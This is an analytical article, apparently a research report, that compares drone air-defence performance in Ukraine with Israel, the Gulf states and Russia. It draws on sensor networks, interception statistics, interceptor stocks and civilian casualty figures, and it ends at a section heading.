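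At $400 to $500 each, 9,500 sensors cost less than $5 million, about the price of one advanced Patriot interceptor. Euromaidan Press' *“It’s crazy!” NATO marvels at Ukraine’s cheap acoustic sensor system* quotes a higher figure from Tom Goffus, a NATO assistant secretary general, who said Ukraine covers its entire territory up to 1,000 meters with acoustic sensors for less than €50 million. His figure may include communications, software and upkeep, or more than one network. Either sum is a small fraction of the cost of a national radar system.

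The covering formula gives a rough estimate of the range the microphones need. If 10,000 sensors were spread evenly over Ukraine's 604,000 km², each would cover 60 km² and have to detect drones up to 4.8 km away. UNITED24 Media's *Sky Fortress, Ukraine's Acoustic Detection System That Tracks Drones Cheap and Fast* cites an engineer at the company, who said NATO has committed money for 15,000 more. With 25,000 sensors, the required range would fall to 3 km.

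Sound also takes 14 seconds to travel 4.8 km. In that time an ordinary Shahed flies 700 meters, but a drone flying at 600 km/h covers more than 2 km, so the network's estimate of its position is already badly out of date.

Radars give faster and more precise tracks, but each can detect a drone flying at 30 meters only out to about 35 km. Colonel Pavlo Yelizarov, the air force's deputy commander, said in April 2026 that radar positions had sometimes been chosen locally. The air force now chooses them by a common logic and changes them after studying each attack, according to Fakty's *Дрони-перехоплювачі вже літають до 700 км/год* (2026).

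He also described a change in how the air force measures success. The main goal used to be keeping drones from hitting a particular region. Now the air force counts how many drones enter and leave an area, and treats every drone that leaves as a failure. Under the old standard, a region could have been scored a success even if the drones flew on to its neighbor, a form of target substitution.

### Guns, jammers and aircraft

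The cheapest shots come from mobile fire groups, small crews who drive to a drone's expected route with machine guns or light antiaircraft guns. A heavy machine gun can hit a drone only within a kilometer or two, and larger guns within about five, so the crews depend on the microphones and radars to get into position in time.

A crew has about a minute to react once a Shahed comes close. Jet-powered drones can cut that to as little as six seconds, according to Katola (2026), *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production*. Speed explains only part of the drop, because a drone flying three times as fast should still leave about 20 seconds. Later detection probably accounts for some of the rest, and six seconds is the worst case.

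Ukraine also jams drones to send them off course, but it doesn't publish how many jammers it has or how far they reach. Aircraft cover distances that trucks can't. Helicopters and old propeller planes with machine guns hunt drones too, air force spokesman Yurii Ihnat told Myre in *Ukraine's air defenses are proving to be a weak point* (NPR, August 2026). Fighter jets flew more than 1,100 cover missions in October 2026, about 35 a day, according to UNN's *Ukraine's Defense Forces destroyed more than 8,000 aerial targets in October* (2026). The F-16s among them are running short of air-to-air missiles, which they also need against cruise missiles, the Hindustan Times reported in September.

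### Interceptor drones and short-range missiles

An interceptor drone is a small, fast drone that a pilot on the ground steers into a Shahed. Ukrainian models typically cost a few thousand dollars, a fraction of what a Shahed costs. Yelizarov called them economical and promising but said they work only if the radar data is good, the drone is reliable and the pilot is well trained. He trusts short-range missiles more and says no single weapon is enough.

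Yelizarov's review shows how much the pilots matter. Of the air force's more than 300 interceptor crews, 170 did not shoot down a single Shahed in a year, according to Censor.NET's *170 of more than 300 Air Force drone interceptor crews failed*. Only 66 crews shot down more than ten. In one region, 24 of 28 crews had shot down nothing. Some crews may have been stationed where few drones passed, so the numbers don't prove that all 170 were bad at their job. He concluded that Ukraine already had enough people and needed to organize them better.

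By May 2026 every region had an air force battalion with mobile fire groups, interceptor drone groups and short-range missiles, he said in Censor.NET's *Air Force battalions equipped with interceptor drones are present in every region*. New aircraft also launched interceptor drones, which made jet-powered Shaheds easier to catch. The integrated radar network was still being built.

### Why the crews are not spread evenly

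In a March 2026 interview with the journalist Yanina Sokolova, which UNIAN summarized, Yelizarov explained why having a battalion in every region does not protect every region equally. The best-trained brigades are near the front and in the border regions. They destroy up to 50 percent of the drones, but Russia sends so many that a large share still reaches the interior, where the Shaheds fly in groups.

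He said it is impossible to place drone crews evenly across so large a country, and that if the crews stand in three rows and 15 Shaheds come, half will get past. Arithmetic supports this estimate. If one crew in each row can reach the group, and each crew has time for two or three attempts, the crews get six to nine attempts in total. To stop half the Shaheds, they would have to hit on nearly every attempt.

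Spreading the 300 crews evenly would make this worse. Each crew would have to guard about 2,000 km² and reach 28 km in every direction. In most places, one crew would face the whole group of drones alone, and nobody could go off duty.

If the border brigades do stop half of the drones, the defenses behind them have to stop 80 percent of the rest for the total to reach 90 percent. Much of Ukraine's success therefore depends on defenses deeper inside the country, which don't protect people near the border.

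Yelizarov also said that Israel's dome would be a small spot on Ukraine's, and that a country can fill a small spot with expensive missiles but not an area the size of Ukraine. Ukraine has approved its own design and is building it. Yelizarov gave no details, but the design presumably includes the battalions and the shared radar network.

### What the system costs

Ukraine has not published a yearly cost for the whole system, and allies donated much of the equipment, so the cost can only be estimated within rough limits. In October 2026 Ukraine stopped 4,859 strike drones. Firing two $3,000 interceptor drones for every drone stopped would have cost $29 million that month, or about $350 million over a year at that rate. Firing two Patriots for every drone stopped would have cost more than $40 billion for that one month.

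Covering every point in the country gives the upper limit. Ukraine would need 2,300 sites with a 10 km radius, which would cost $60 billion a year at the $26 million per site derived from CBO's base defense. That is close to the $65 billion that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated Ukraine spent on its entire military in 2024. The true cost must lie well between the lower and upper limits, probably in the billions, since crews, aircraft and missiles cost far more than the cheap drones.

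### Drones launched and stopped

After each attack, Ukraine's air force reports how many drones it detected and how many its forces shot down or "suppressed", mostly by jamming. Nearly every published interception rate is based on those reports, so agreement among groups that add them up is not independent confirmation.

Russia launched more than four times as many drones in 2025 as the 13,300 it launched in 2024, according to the trade publication Unmanned Airspace. The share that Ukraine stopped fell from 98 percent in February to 80 percent in October, then was 84 percent in November and 81 percent in December. Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. XIV* (2026) reports that Russia launched more than 6,000 long-range drones in July 2025, 4,442 in January 2026 and 5,059 in February. For August 2025, *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol VIII* (Welsch, 2025) gives a count of 4,207, while *Scale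 of Russia's long-range attacks on Ukraine eases in August* (Brennan, 2025) gives 4,060, based on air force data.

The table covers months with figures for both launches and interceptions. The October 2025 launch figure comes from Daily Sabah (2025), and the December figure comes from Anokhin's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (2026). For April 2026, the launch figure comes from the Institute for Science and International Security's *Monthly Analysis Of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* (2026), and the number of drones that got through comes from the Konrad Adenauer Foundation (2026). All figures from May on come from a joint project of the news site OBOZ.UA and the analyst group Information Resistance.

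| Month | Launched | Stopped | Got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 5,298 | 80% | 1,060 |
| December 2025 | 5,131 | 81% | 970 |
| April 2026 | 6,583 | 89% | 722 |
| May 2026 | 8,150 | 94% | 508 |
| June 2026 | 5,749 | 92% | 460 |
| July 2026 | 4,515 | 90% | 442 |
| August 2026 | 5,004 | 86% | 697 |
| September 2026 | 6,438 | 87% | 863 |
| October 2026 | 6,076 | 87% | 782 |
| November 2026 | 5,990 | 87% | 808 |

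The number of drones Russia launches is a poor guide to how many get through. Russia launched a record number in May, but about 60 percent more got through in November, when it launched a quarter fewer. Most drones that get through do damage. In April, 722 drones evaded the defenses and Russia hit 595 targets, compared with 671 drones and 515 targets in March.

### Three answers for one month

For October 2026 there are at least three interception rates, and they differ by 12 percentage points.

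Ukraine destroyed 87 percent of the drones by Information Resistance's count, but a smaller share by the air force's own totals. Ihnat said on television on November 2 that Russia had launched over 4,000 jet-powered drones and over 4,700 ordinary ones, according to the broadcaster Channel 24. UNN's figures for the month add up to 7,143 drones destroyed, at most 82 percent of Ihnat's total. Information Resistance counted some 2,600 fewer launches than Ihnat, perhaps because it left out daytime attacks.

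The General Staff reported that Ukraine stopped 4,859 of 6,473 strike drones, or 75 percent, according to UA.NEWS's *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026). This count leaves out decoys, which draw fire away from the armed drones. Including decoys raises the average because nearly all of them are counted as stopped. The General Staff's rate is the most useful one for judging danger to people, though decoys are becoming more dangerous. Channel 24 reports that a new version of the Gerbera decoy carries a warhead of up to 25 kg.

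By the General Staff's count, 1,614 strike drones got through in October, about twice the table's figure. The official counts are not fully consistent with each other either. On September 1, Ihnat put the interception rate for jet drones at around 60 percent and said that Russia had launched more than 2,800 of them in August, according to *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, September 1, 2026* (2026) by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group. But *Ukraine’s air defense intercepted more than 4,600 aerial targets in August*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, lists 1,460 shot down, which is at most 52 percent of those launched. Jamming may account for the difference.

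The private tallies also contain errors. *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026) counts 6,421 drones in November and an interception rate of 82 percent, compared with 87 percent in the table. The same summary lists 159 missiles launched and 194 shot down by Ukraine, which is impossible.

Ukraine also has reasons to distort its interception rates. High rates reassure the public and show donors that their money is working, while low rates support requests for more weapons. For much of August the government stopped publishing its results against ballistic missiles, which were very poor because Patriot interceptors had nearly run out. It kept publishing its results against drones, so outsiders can at least follow the trend, which is more trustworthy than any single rate.

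### The effect of jet engines

Conflict Intelligence Team's *Dispatch, Sep 3–7, 2026* (2026) reports calculations by the volunteer project Shahed Tracker that Ukraine stopped 92 percent of Russian drones in May, 90 percent in June, 87 percent in July and 83 percent in August. The average fell because Russia launched five times as many jet-powered drones in July as in June. Ukraine still stopped 90 to 95 percent of the propeller-driven ones. NPR's August 2026 report that Ukraine shoots down more than 90 percent of Russian drones was a fair description of May and June, but was already out of date for drones as a whole.

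The jet-powered drones fly at 400 to 600 km/h, and the Hindustan Times reports that Russia makes 3,000 a month. Mobile gun crews lose most of their usefulness at those speeds, so the defense relies more on interceptor drones and missiles, which cost much more per shot, according to Quwa's *Ukrainian Defence News*. An interceptor drone built to chase Shaheds at 300 km/h can't catch a jet from behind, so its pilot gets one chance to hit it head-on.

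Ukraine has recovered part of the loss. Yelizarov says interceptor drones now reach up to 700 km/h, and the new Sting S had shot down its first jet drones by September. The interception rate for jet drones rose from about 60 percent in August to 66 percent in October. In the last full week of November it was 77 percent, compared with 91 percent for other drones, according to UA.NEWS's *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. The overall rate was 83 percent because jet drones made up nearly 60 percent of launches that week.

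Ukraine's defense took years to build, but it lost much of its margin in one summer when the attacker changed the engine in its drones. The loss might have been greater, but the microphones, radars and command network already covered the country, so Ukraine mainly had to replace its interceptors.

### What the casualty figures show

The interception rates don't measure harm to civilians. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine verified at least 2,957 civilians killed and 17,218 injured from January to October 2026, compared with 2,127 killed and 10,254 injured in the same months of 2025. Deaths rose 39 percent and injuries 68 percent. The mission reported a combined rise of 63 percent, which some news accounts give as a rise "compared to 2025", wrongly suggesting the whole year.

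Long-range drones caused only some of those deaths, so comparing the total with the drone interception rate would be a mistake. The mission's breakdown for October 2026 separates the causes.

| Weapon | Killed | Injured | Share of all casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles and drones | 177 | 1,108 | 55% |
| Glide bombs | 92 | 331 | 18% |
| Short-range drones | 68 | 380 | 19% |
| Everything else | 35 | 162 | 8% |

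A glide bomb is an ordinary bomb with wings and a guidance kit, which a jet releases from tens of kilometers away. It has no engine, arrives within minutes and weighs hundreds of kilograms, so the defenses built for Shaheds hardly affect it. More than half of the people killed in October died from weapons other than long-range missiles and drones. On November 2, bombs struck a school in Komyshuvakha, in the southeast, and an underground shelter where people had gathered for aid. *In Ukraine Civilians Die at Alarming Rates Amid Intensifying Attacks* (UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, 2026) reports that Ukrainian authorities put the death toll at 72, with four missing.

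People's risk depends heavily on where they live. In October, 25 people died in Kyiv, while 29 died in Kramatorsk and 27 in Sloviansk, two much smaller cities near the eastern front. Before the invasion, Kyiv had about 12 times as many residents as those two cities combined. Based on prewar populations, the death rate in Kramatorsk and Sloviansk was about 25 times Kyiv's, and the true gap is wider because many people have left the two cities.

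The figures put missiles and long-range drones in one category, so they do not show how many people died because a drone got past the defenses. The published totals also do not separate direct hits from falling wreckage. The counts are minimums, and the mission has no access to occupied territory, where Russian authorities claimed at least 90 deaths in October. The mission could verify almost none of them.

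The number of people the defense saved is also unknown, though October's figures allow a crude estimate. If drones caused all 177 long-range deaths, and the 4,859 strike drones Ukraine stopped would have been as deadly as the 1,614 that got through, about 530 more people would have died that month without the defense. This estimate is biased upward because missiles caused some of the 177 deaths, and downward because Russia could have aimed far more freely if Ukraine hadn't shot back.

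### Kherson and the front line

Kherson lies on the right bank of the Dnipro River, and Russian forces hold the other side. A UN commission of inquiry concluded in May 2025 that Russian drone operators had systematically attacked civilians along more than 100 km of the right bank since July 2024. The attacks had killed almost 150 people and injured hundreds. The commission found that they amounted to murder as a crime against humanity, partly because the operators could see through the drones' cameras whom they were about to hit. Residents described being hunted while walking, cycling or driving.

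People near the front call this a "human safari", and military analysts now use the phrase too. ISW's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* lists such targeting among the tactics Russia used, along with glide bombs and Shaheds, to weaken Ukrainian defenses. According to the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, hunting people is now part of the training for Russian drone pilots in some places.

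The nationwide system does little for these people. A drone launched across a river arrives in a few minutes, before a mobile crew from another district could set out, and its small electric motor is much harder to hear than a Shahed's engine. Short-range drones are also far more numerous. Ukraine's forces neutralized more than 43,000 of them in October, nearly 1,400 a day and about six times the number of long-range drones they stopped. Soldiers and their vehicles are the usual targets, but civilians live among them. In late November, local authorities in Zaporizhzhia region counted more than 700 Russian drones in 24 hours, and the attacks killed at least one person and injured five, according to Fakti.bg's *Russia reports massive Ukrainian attack involving 1,246 drones*.

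Protection near the front comes from whatever is close at hand, such as a jammer on a vehicle, a soldier with a shotgun or netting over a road. Even long-range drones are harder to stop there. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation reported that Ukraine's air force suspects Russia sent more Shaheds to the front in June because they do more damage there and crews have less chance to intercept them.

Kherson region had fewer casualties in October 2026 than in previous months, with 6 people killed and 105 injured. The UN mission thinks a temporary local cease-fire around Oleshky, across the river from Kherson city, may partly explain the drop. During the cease-fire, the mission recorded civilian casualties only from mines and none from attacks anywhere in the region, a result that no defensive equipment there has achieved.

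### Kyiv by daylight

For a long time, Russia sent most of its drones at night. But on August 20, 2026, after an overnight bombardment had killed 15 people in Kyiv, a steady stream of drones during the day killed two more, according to Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (2026). The data journalism site Texty counted more than 630 drones over the city between August 1 and October 20, nearly eight a day and twice as many as a year earlier. Together they flew almost half the Earth's circumference over Kyiv, or about 30 km each, according to Rannou's *Russian drones flew nearly half of Earth's circumference over Kyiv* (2026).

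On the morning of December 1, Russia launched a combined attack that killed five people in Kyiv and cut electricity, heat and water to parts of the city, according to UA.NEWS's *debris from a Russian drone struck a nine-story building* (2026). Around 11 a.m., a drone or drone wreckage fell in front of an apartment tower, and residents told UN monitors they saw the bodies of passersby afterward.

The next day Russia launched 35 jet-powered drones between 7:00 and 18:30, and 29 headed for Kyiv. Most resembled the Geran-5, a Russian jet drone that performs almost as well as a cruise missile. The air force said it shot down a significant number on the approaches but didn't say how many. Infokava's *Russian daytime jet-drone attack on Kyiv kills 10, damages German embassy* reports 10 dead and more than 50 injured in the city, two more dead in the surrounding region, and damage to almost 40 residential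 buildings. One drone came down about 30 meters from the German embassy. The dead included a National Opera musician and a university employee who was at work.

Residents had little time to react that afternoon. An air raid alert sounded at 13:35, and by 13:46 air defenses were firing over the city center. A drone flying at 600 km/h covers 110 km in 11 minutes, while an ordinary Shahed covers 33 km.

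Overnight, Ukraine stopped 76 of 88 drones, including 29 of 36 jet-powered ones, but Russia still hit 11 places, according to UA.NEWS's *Russia attacked Ukraine with strike drones; air defense forces destroyed 76 targets* (2026). On the morning of December 3, a strike on a Kyiv shopping complex killed five people. Interfax-Ukraine (2026) reports that the authorities counted at least 33 killed and 217 injured in Kyiv, Kharkiv and Zaporizhzhia over the three days. A missile in Kharkiv and a glide bomb in Zaporizhzhia caused 11 of those deaths, so long-range drones caused at most 22 of the 33 counted.

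The attack of December 2 was much deadlier per drone than Russia's usual attacks. It killed 12 people with 35 drones, or one for every three launched. In October, Russia killed 177 people with about 9,300 long-range drones and missiles, or one for every 52. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because December 2 was an unusually bad day and jet drones are harder to stop than the average October drone. But the attack also came when people were at work and on the street, and Russia often launches more than 35 drones in one night.

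### How far the defense protects everyone

Ukraine has come close to protecting its whole population from one weapon, the slow, propeller-driven Shahed drone. Its sensors cover the airspace below 1,000 meters over all 600,000 km² of the country, and its forces stop about nine in ten Shaheds, mostly without expensive missiles. The microphones in the sensor network are the easiest part for other countries to copy. A similar set of microphones would cost less than fully equipping one American base against drones.

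The same defense stops fewer jets, does almost nothing against glide bombs and short-range drones, and protects people near the Russian border less than those far inland.

Russia's choice of targets, as well as Ukraine's defense, keeps casualties down. Most of the drones and missiles Russia launched in November were aimed at energy, transport and other infrastructure, according to Owl Insight. By a crude calculation, if every long-range weapon launched in October had been as deadly as the drones of December 2, the toll would have been more than 3,000 people instead of 177, with the same interception rate.

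Ukraine also has unusual advantages. After years under fire, its crews are probably the most experienced in the world, and it has a mobilized army, foreign money and civilians who put up with closed airspace. Even so, by official counts, about a quarter of the strike drones got through in October 2026, roughly 50 a day.

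## How defenses compare in Israel, the Gulf states and Russia

Israel, the Arab states of the Gulf and Russia have all faced large numbers of long-range drones since 2024. They range in size from Bahrain, which is about as large as New York City, to Russia, which is more than 20,000 times larger. Colonel Yelizarov's remark that Israel's dome would be a small spot on Ukraine's implies that small countries are easier to defend. If size decided the outcome, smaller countries would stop a larger share of the drones.

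### Israel

The Israeli military counted about 170 drones, more than 30 cruise missiles and about 120 ballistic missiles in Iran's attack of April 2024, and said that none of the drones reached Israel. American, British, French and Jordanian aircraft helped shoot down the drones. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, Israeli F-35 fighters found drones for older F-15s and F-16s to shoot, and helicopter crews used tracks from the F-35s and ground radar to get within range for rockets and guns. Israel also relied heavily on Iron Dome, a ground-based system that fires relatively cheap missiles, which left other units free to deal with ballistic missiles. The Americans planned their part separately, and Israel didn't let its pilots share a radio frequency with them.

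Such loose coordination could work because the defenders had so much room. A Shahed needs more than five hours to reach Israel from Iran, but only about 40 minutes to cross Israel at its widest point. Much of the shooting took place over or near Jordan, Syria and Iraq, so the depth of the defense lay mostly outside Israel.

In its 12-day war with Israel in June 2025, Iran launched around 550 ballistic missiles, according to CSIS's *The Depleting Missile Defense Interceptor Inventory*, and roughly 1,000 drones, by Israeli counts. The Israeli military reported stopping about 86 percent of the missiles and more than 99 percent of the drones, though one drone hit a house in the northern town of Beit She'an. American forces reportedly fired over 150 THAAD interceptors and about 80 ship-launched SM-3s, all at ballistic missiles.

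Drones launched by Iran's allies have done better against the same defenses. In October 2024 a Hezbollah drone from Lebanon hit an army base near Binyamina and killed four soldiers without setting off a siren. Lebanon borders Israel, so the drone needed well under an hour to arrive, and hills hide low-flying drones from radar. Drones have also got through from much farther away. In July 2024 a drone from Yemen flew more than 2,000 km, approached Tel Aviv from the sea and killed a man in his apartment. The military said its crews had detected the drone but did not identify it as a threat. In September 2025 another drone from Yemen injured about 20 people in Eilat. Each of these attacks involved only a few drones.

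Iran launched far more drones at the Gulf states than at Israel after Israel and the United States went to war with it on February 28, 2026. According to an Israeli report described in The New Arab's *Iran 'targeted Gulf with more missiles and drones than Israel'*, Iran launched about 100 drones at Israel and 2,000 at the Gulf states in the first four days. The newspaper couldn't verify the numbers, and the report's own figures for the six Gulf states add up to only about 1,350, which is still more than 13 times the figure for Israel.

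### The Gulf states

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) received the most Iranian missiles and drones. On the first day, Iran fired 137 missiles and 209 drones at it, and missiles or debris struck Dubai's airport, a port and a landmark hotel, according to Arab News' *GCC received 83% of Iran’s missiles and drones*.

At first the UAE's defense ministry reported how many drones it had missed. Official counts that Mills (2026) compiled for Reuters in early March listed 812 drones detected, 755 intercepted (93 percent) and 57 fallen on UAE territory. By March 10 the totals were 1,475 detected and 1,385 intercepted (94 percent), according to Sharjah24's *UAE air defenses intercept 8 ballistic missiles and 26 drones* (2026). That day the UAE intercepted 26 of 35 drones (74 percent), and the other 9 fell inside the country.

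The next day the ministry announced that it had intercepted 1,514 drones in total, Aletihad reported. That total adds 39 new drones to the 1,475 detected by March 10, so it includes the 90 that had got through. When the two sides agreed to a ceasefire on April 8, the ministry's total was 2,256 drones "engaged", according to Aletihad's *UAE air defences engage 17 ballistic missiles, 35 UAVs* (2026). Fainberg and Fadlon's *The UAE’s First Sustained Air Defense Stress Test*, an analysis from Tel Aviv University, counts all 2,256 as interceptions and puts the rate consistently above 95 percent, while warning that censorship makes it hard to verify. The ministry's last complete figures suggest a slightly lower rate. If drones kept getting through at the rate of early March, nearly 140 of the 2,256, or about 6 percent, had done so by the ceasefire.

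The early counts also show no drones lost at sea. The ministry reported that 13 ballistic missiles had fallen into the sea, but the drones it intercepted and the drones that fell on land add up exactly to the total detected. Some of the hundreds of Shaheds crossing the Gulf must have crashed on the way, so the ministry either left them out or counted them as intercepted. Counting them as intercepted would inflate the interception rate.

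Kuwait's figures are harder to interpret. According to the Arab Times, a military spokesman said that on one day in early March, Kuwaiti forces intercepted all 27 ballistic missiles they detected but engaged only 33 of 109 drones. He did not explain what happened to the other 76. Some may have passed through Kuwaiti airspace on their way elsewhere, or headed for places outside the range of any defense. By June 11, Kuwait's military said it had "detected and destroyed" 893 drones, according to Gulf News' *Military says no casualties reported after overnight swarm of hostile UAVs* (2026). Taken literally, that means it destroyed every drone it detected, but on one day in April the same military reported strikes on oil facilities, power stations and desalination plants, according to the Arab Times (2026).

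Qatar and Bahrain stopped a smaller share of drones than the UAE. Qatar stopped 24 of the first 39 drones, or 62 percent. Over the first six days, Qatar stopped 72 percent and Bahrain 71 percent, according to Asianet Newsable's *GCC Defenses Blaze as 2,000+ Iranian Missiles, 1500 Drones Shot Down* (2026), which doesn't name the source of its tally. By April 9, Bahrain said it had destroyed 515 drones, but it didn't say how many Iran had launched (Arab Times, *Bahrain Intercepts 515 Drones and 194 Missiles to Date*, 2026).

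Regional totals are even less reliable. Kurdistan24's *Iran Launches Over 7,000 Attacks on Gulf States Since February, Report Says* cites a newspaper's count of 7,028 missile and drone attacks up to early June, but its figures for the six countries add to 6,737. It also lists 737 attacks on Qatar, more than twice the 316 that Jalal, in *83% of Iran-Linked Attacks Struck Arab States*, counted over the first 39 days.

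### What got hit

Hits on the ground are a partial check on the ministries' claims. ACLED, which records incidents in armed conflicts, counted at least 172 attacks by Iran and its Iraqi allies on non-military infrastructure in the six Gulf states between February 28 and July 30. One attack can involve many drones or missiles, so this count doesn't give an interception rate, but it shows that more than a trivial number got through. The Irish Times' *How shrinking weapons stockpiles could affect the Iran conflict* (2026) listed hotels, airports, energy facilities and American bases among the places hit in the first week.

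Fainberg and Fadlon argue that the UAE's defense largely achieved its economic purpose because infrastructure and finance kept running with little disruption. That may be true of the country as a whole, but there were costly exceptions. On March 28, a strike shut down a large aluminum plant in Abu Dhabi, and repairs may take up to a year. On the day of the ceasefire, debris from a successful interception set fires at the Habshan gas complex, injured three people and stopped work, according to The National's *Live updates* (2026). In Kuwait, drone debris killed a child in a residential area.

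The UAE counted 13 deaths by April 8, including two members of its armed forces and one of their contractors. Iran had fired about 2,800 drones and missiles at the country by then, or 217 for each death, compared with 52 for each death in Ukraine in October 2026.

### How fast the interceptors ran down

Gulf countries fired at least 2,400 interceptors in the first month, close to their known prewar stocks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sustained Iran Missile Attacks Add Pressure on US to Defend Gulf* (2026). *Iranian attacks have nearly depleted air defence missile stocks in Gulf states* (Diakonov, 2026), citing the same Bloomberg research, puts the prewar stock at fewer than 2,800 Patriot missiles, which would mean that at least 85 percent was gone in about 30 days. Kelly Grieco, an analyst at the Stimson Center in Washington, told Bloomberg that without American support most of these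 countries "would have nothing left".

The Gulf states probably fired only a small share of those Patriots at drones. Iran had launched almost 1,200 ballistic missiles and 4,000 Shaheds at the Gulf by the end of March, and standard doctrine is to fire two interceptors at each target. The ballistic missiles would have taken about 2,400, which suggests that Bloomberg's minimum comes from this rule. The Shaheds would have taken another 8,000. The Gulf states owned far fewer than that, so they must have stopped most of the drones with other weapons. The UAE used F-16 and Mirage fighters, Apache helicopters and the short-range Pantsir, a Russian-made system that combines guns and missiles.

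The shortage still matters for drone defense because a battery without missiles can't stop anything, and the stocks fell quickly. Fabian Hoffmann, a missile analyst cited by Hvylya, estimated that the UAE used about 200 interceptors in the first days, or 20 to 40 percent of its stock. At that pace it would have nearly run out within a week, but Iran's missile launches then dropped sharply. The UAE and Qatar denied in early March that their stocks were depleted, though a government under attack would have good reason to deny it even if it were true.

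The United States has also used about 65 percent of its prewar Patriot interceptors and 38 percent of its THAAD interceptors, according to a CSIS analysis reported by Army Times (2026). Park estimates in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* that under 1,000 Patriots and about 250 THAAD interceptors remain, and warns that the shortage may force commanders to take more risks. CSIS does not expect the Patriot stock to recover until 2029, according to the Hindustan Times. Lockheed Martin delivered only 620 of the newest Patriot interceptors worldwide last year, so the Gulf's first month of war used up nearly four years of deliveries at that rate.

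The Iran war drained the supply of Patriot missiles that Ukraine depends on, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine seeks more interceptor missiles to bolster air defenses* (2026). In March 2026 Ukraine said it was intercepting about 70 percent of Russia's ballistic missiles. By July the rate had fallen to 20 percent, and on August 5 Ukraine intercepted none.

### Russia

By the covering formula, covering Russia would take 66,000 sites with a 10 km radius, compared with 3 for Bahrain. At $26 million a year per site, the figure derived from CBO's base defense, the Russian network would cost about $1.7 trillion a year, well over half of the country's economic output. The UAE would need about 320 sites, at $8.4 billion a year, or less than 2 percent of its output.

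Russia therefore has to choose what to defend, and it protects Moscow heavily. Since 2023 it has put Pantsirs on rooftops and purpose-built towers around the capital. Ukrainian drones still hit an oil refinery in the Moscow region in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Ukraine's deep strikes leaving Russia short on air defense missiles*. Earlier that month, photographers captured black smoke over St. Petersburg during the city's annual economic forum. Kirichenko (2026) writes in the Kyiv Post article *Russia’s Air Defense Problems Are Growing* that Ukrainian drones hit targets "almost at will". This is a Ukrainian newspaper's judgment of the strikes that succeeded, and it doesn't show how many drones Russia stopped.

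Russia's defense ministry regularly announces how many drones it says it shot down, but not how many Ukraine launched, so its statements don't show what share it intercepted. In March 2025 it claimed to have shot down more than 330 drones in one night, 91 of them over the Moscow region. In late November 2026 Russia reported an attack with 1,246 drones, about six times as many as Russia launches at Ukraine on an average day.

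The strain on Russia's interceptors is better documented, though mostly by Ukraine. Three Ukrainian officials told CBS News that Russia is short of missiles for the S-300, a Soviet-designed system that is still part of its defenses. They said Russia has fired some S-300s at ground targets in Ukraine, and that Ukraine's drone attacks use up missiles Russia might have saved for other threats. They added that Ukraine also strikes the launchers, and that sanctions make it hard to get parts for new ones.

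Ukrainian officials have an interest in making their country's strikes look effective, but Rob Lee, an American analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, also told CBS that Russia is using up many of its missiles at an unsustainable rate. He said Ukraine can build more long-range drones than Russia can build of some air defense missiles. The Ukrainian officials added that Russia still has newer systems and gives priority to making missiles for them. Cheap drones appear to be causing much of the depletion in Russia, whereas expensive ballistic missiles emptied the launchers in the Gulf.

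### The countries side by side

The rates in the table come from the defenders' own counts, except those for Qatar and Bahrain, whose source is unclear. The table gives dates for any rate that covers only part of a campaign. Populations are approximate. Saudi Arabia's lower drone count comes from Jalal, and the higher one comes from Bernama, a Malaysian news agency that compiled official statements.

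| Defender | Territory (km²) | Population | Drones faced | Share stopped | Outside help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahrain, 2026 | 790 | 1.6 million | At least 515 by April 9 | 71% (first six days) | American forces |
| Qatar, 2026 | 11,600 | 3 million | 93 by March 30 | 72% (first six days) | American forces, Ukrainian advisers |
| Kuwait, 2026 | 17,800 | 5 million | At least 893 by June 11 | 30% engaged (March 3–4) | American forces, a British short-range system |
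| Israel, April 2024 | 22,000 | 10 million | 170 | All, by Israel's account | American, British, French and Jordanian aircraft |
| Israel, June 2025 | 22,000 | 10 million | About 1,000 | Over 99% | American interceptors and aircraft |
| UAE, 2026 | 83,600 | 11 million | 1,475 by March 10 | 94% | American Patriot units, Australian radar aircraft, Ukrainian advisers |
| Ukraine, October 2026 | 604,000 | Under 40 million | 6,473 armed drones | 75% | Donated weapons, money and intelligence |
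| Saudi Arabia, 2026 | 2.15 million | 35 million | 846 to 1,006 by early April | Unknown | American forces, Ukrainian advisers |
| Russia, 2026 | 17.1 million | 145 million | 1,246 in one attack | Unknown | No foreign air defense units known |

Smaller countries in the table did not consistently stop a larger share of drones. Bahrain and Qatar, the two smallest, stopped a smaller share than Ukraine if Ukraine's decoys count, and about the same share if they don't. The UAE is more than 100 times as large as Bahrain and stopped a much larger share.

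A small country is easier to cover, but attackers don't send fewer drones because of its size. In the first four days of the war, the UAE faced about 2.4 drones a day per 1,000 km², and Bahrain faced about 29. Ukraine faced 0.3 in October 2026. Small countries also have little depth, so a drone flying into Bahrain comes within reach of only one or two defense sites before it reaches its target.

### Warning time

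Israel has the longest warning time in the table, at five hours for drones from Iran. A drone flying from Iran at the speed of a Shahed takes roughly an hour to reach Qatar or Bahrain and less than half an hour to reach Kuwait, which Iran's allies can also attack from neighboring Iraq. Among these countries, the share of drones stopped rises with warning time. It is lowest in Kuwait, higher in Qatar and Bahrain, and highest in Israel.

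The UAE is an exception to this pattern. Dubai is only about 150 km from the Iranian coast, less than an hour's flight for a drone. But the UAE had fighters, helicopters and its own short-range missiles, and Australia sent an E-7 Wedgetail radar aircraft. These let the country make better use of the little time it had. Warning time matters a lot, but a country with enough money and partners can get more of it.

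### Allied aircraft and allied bombers

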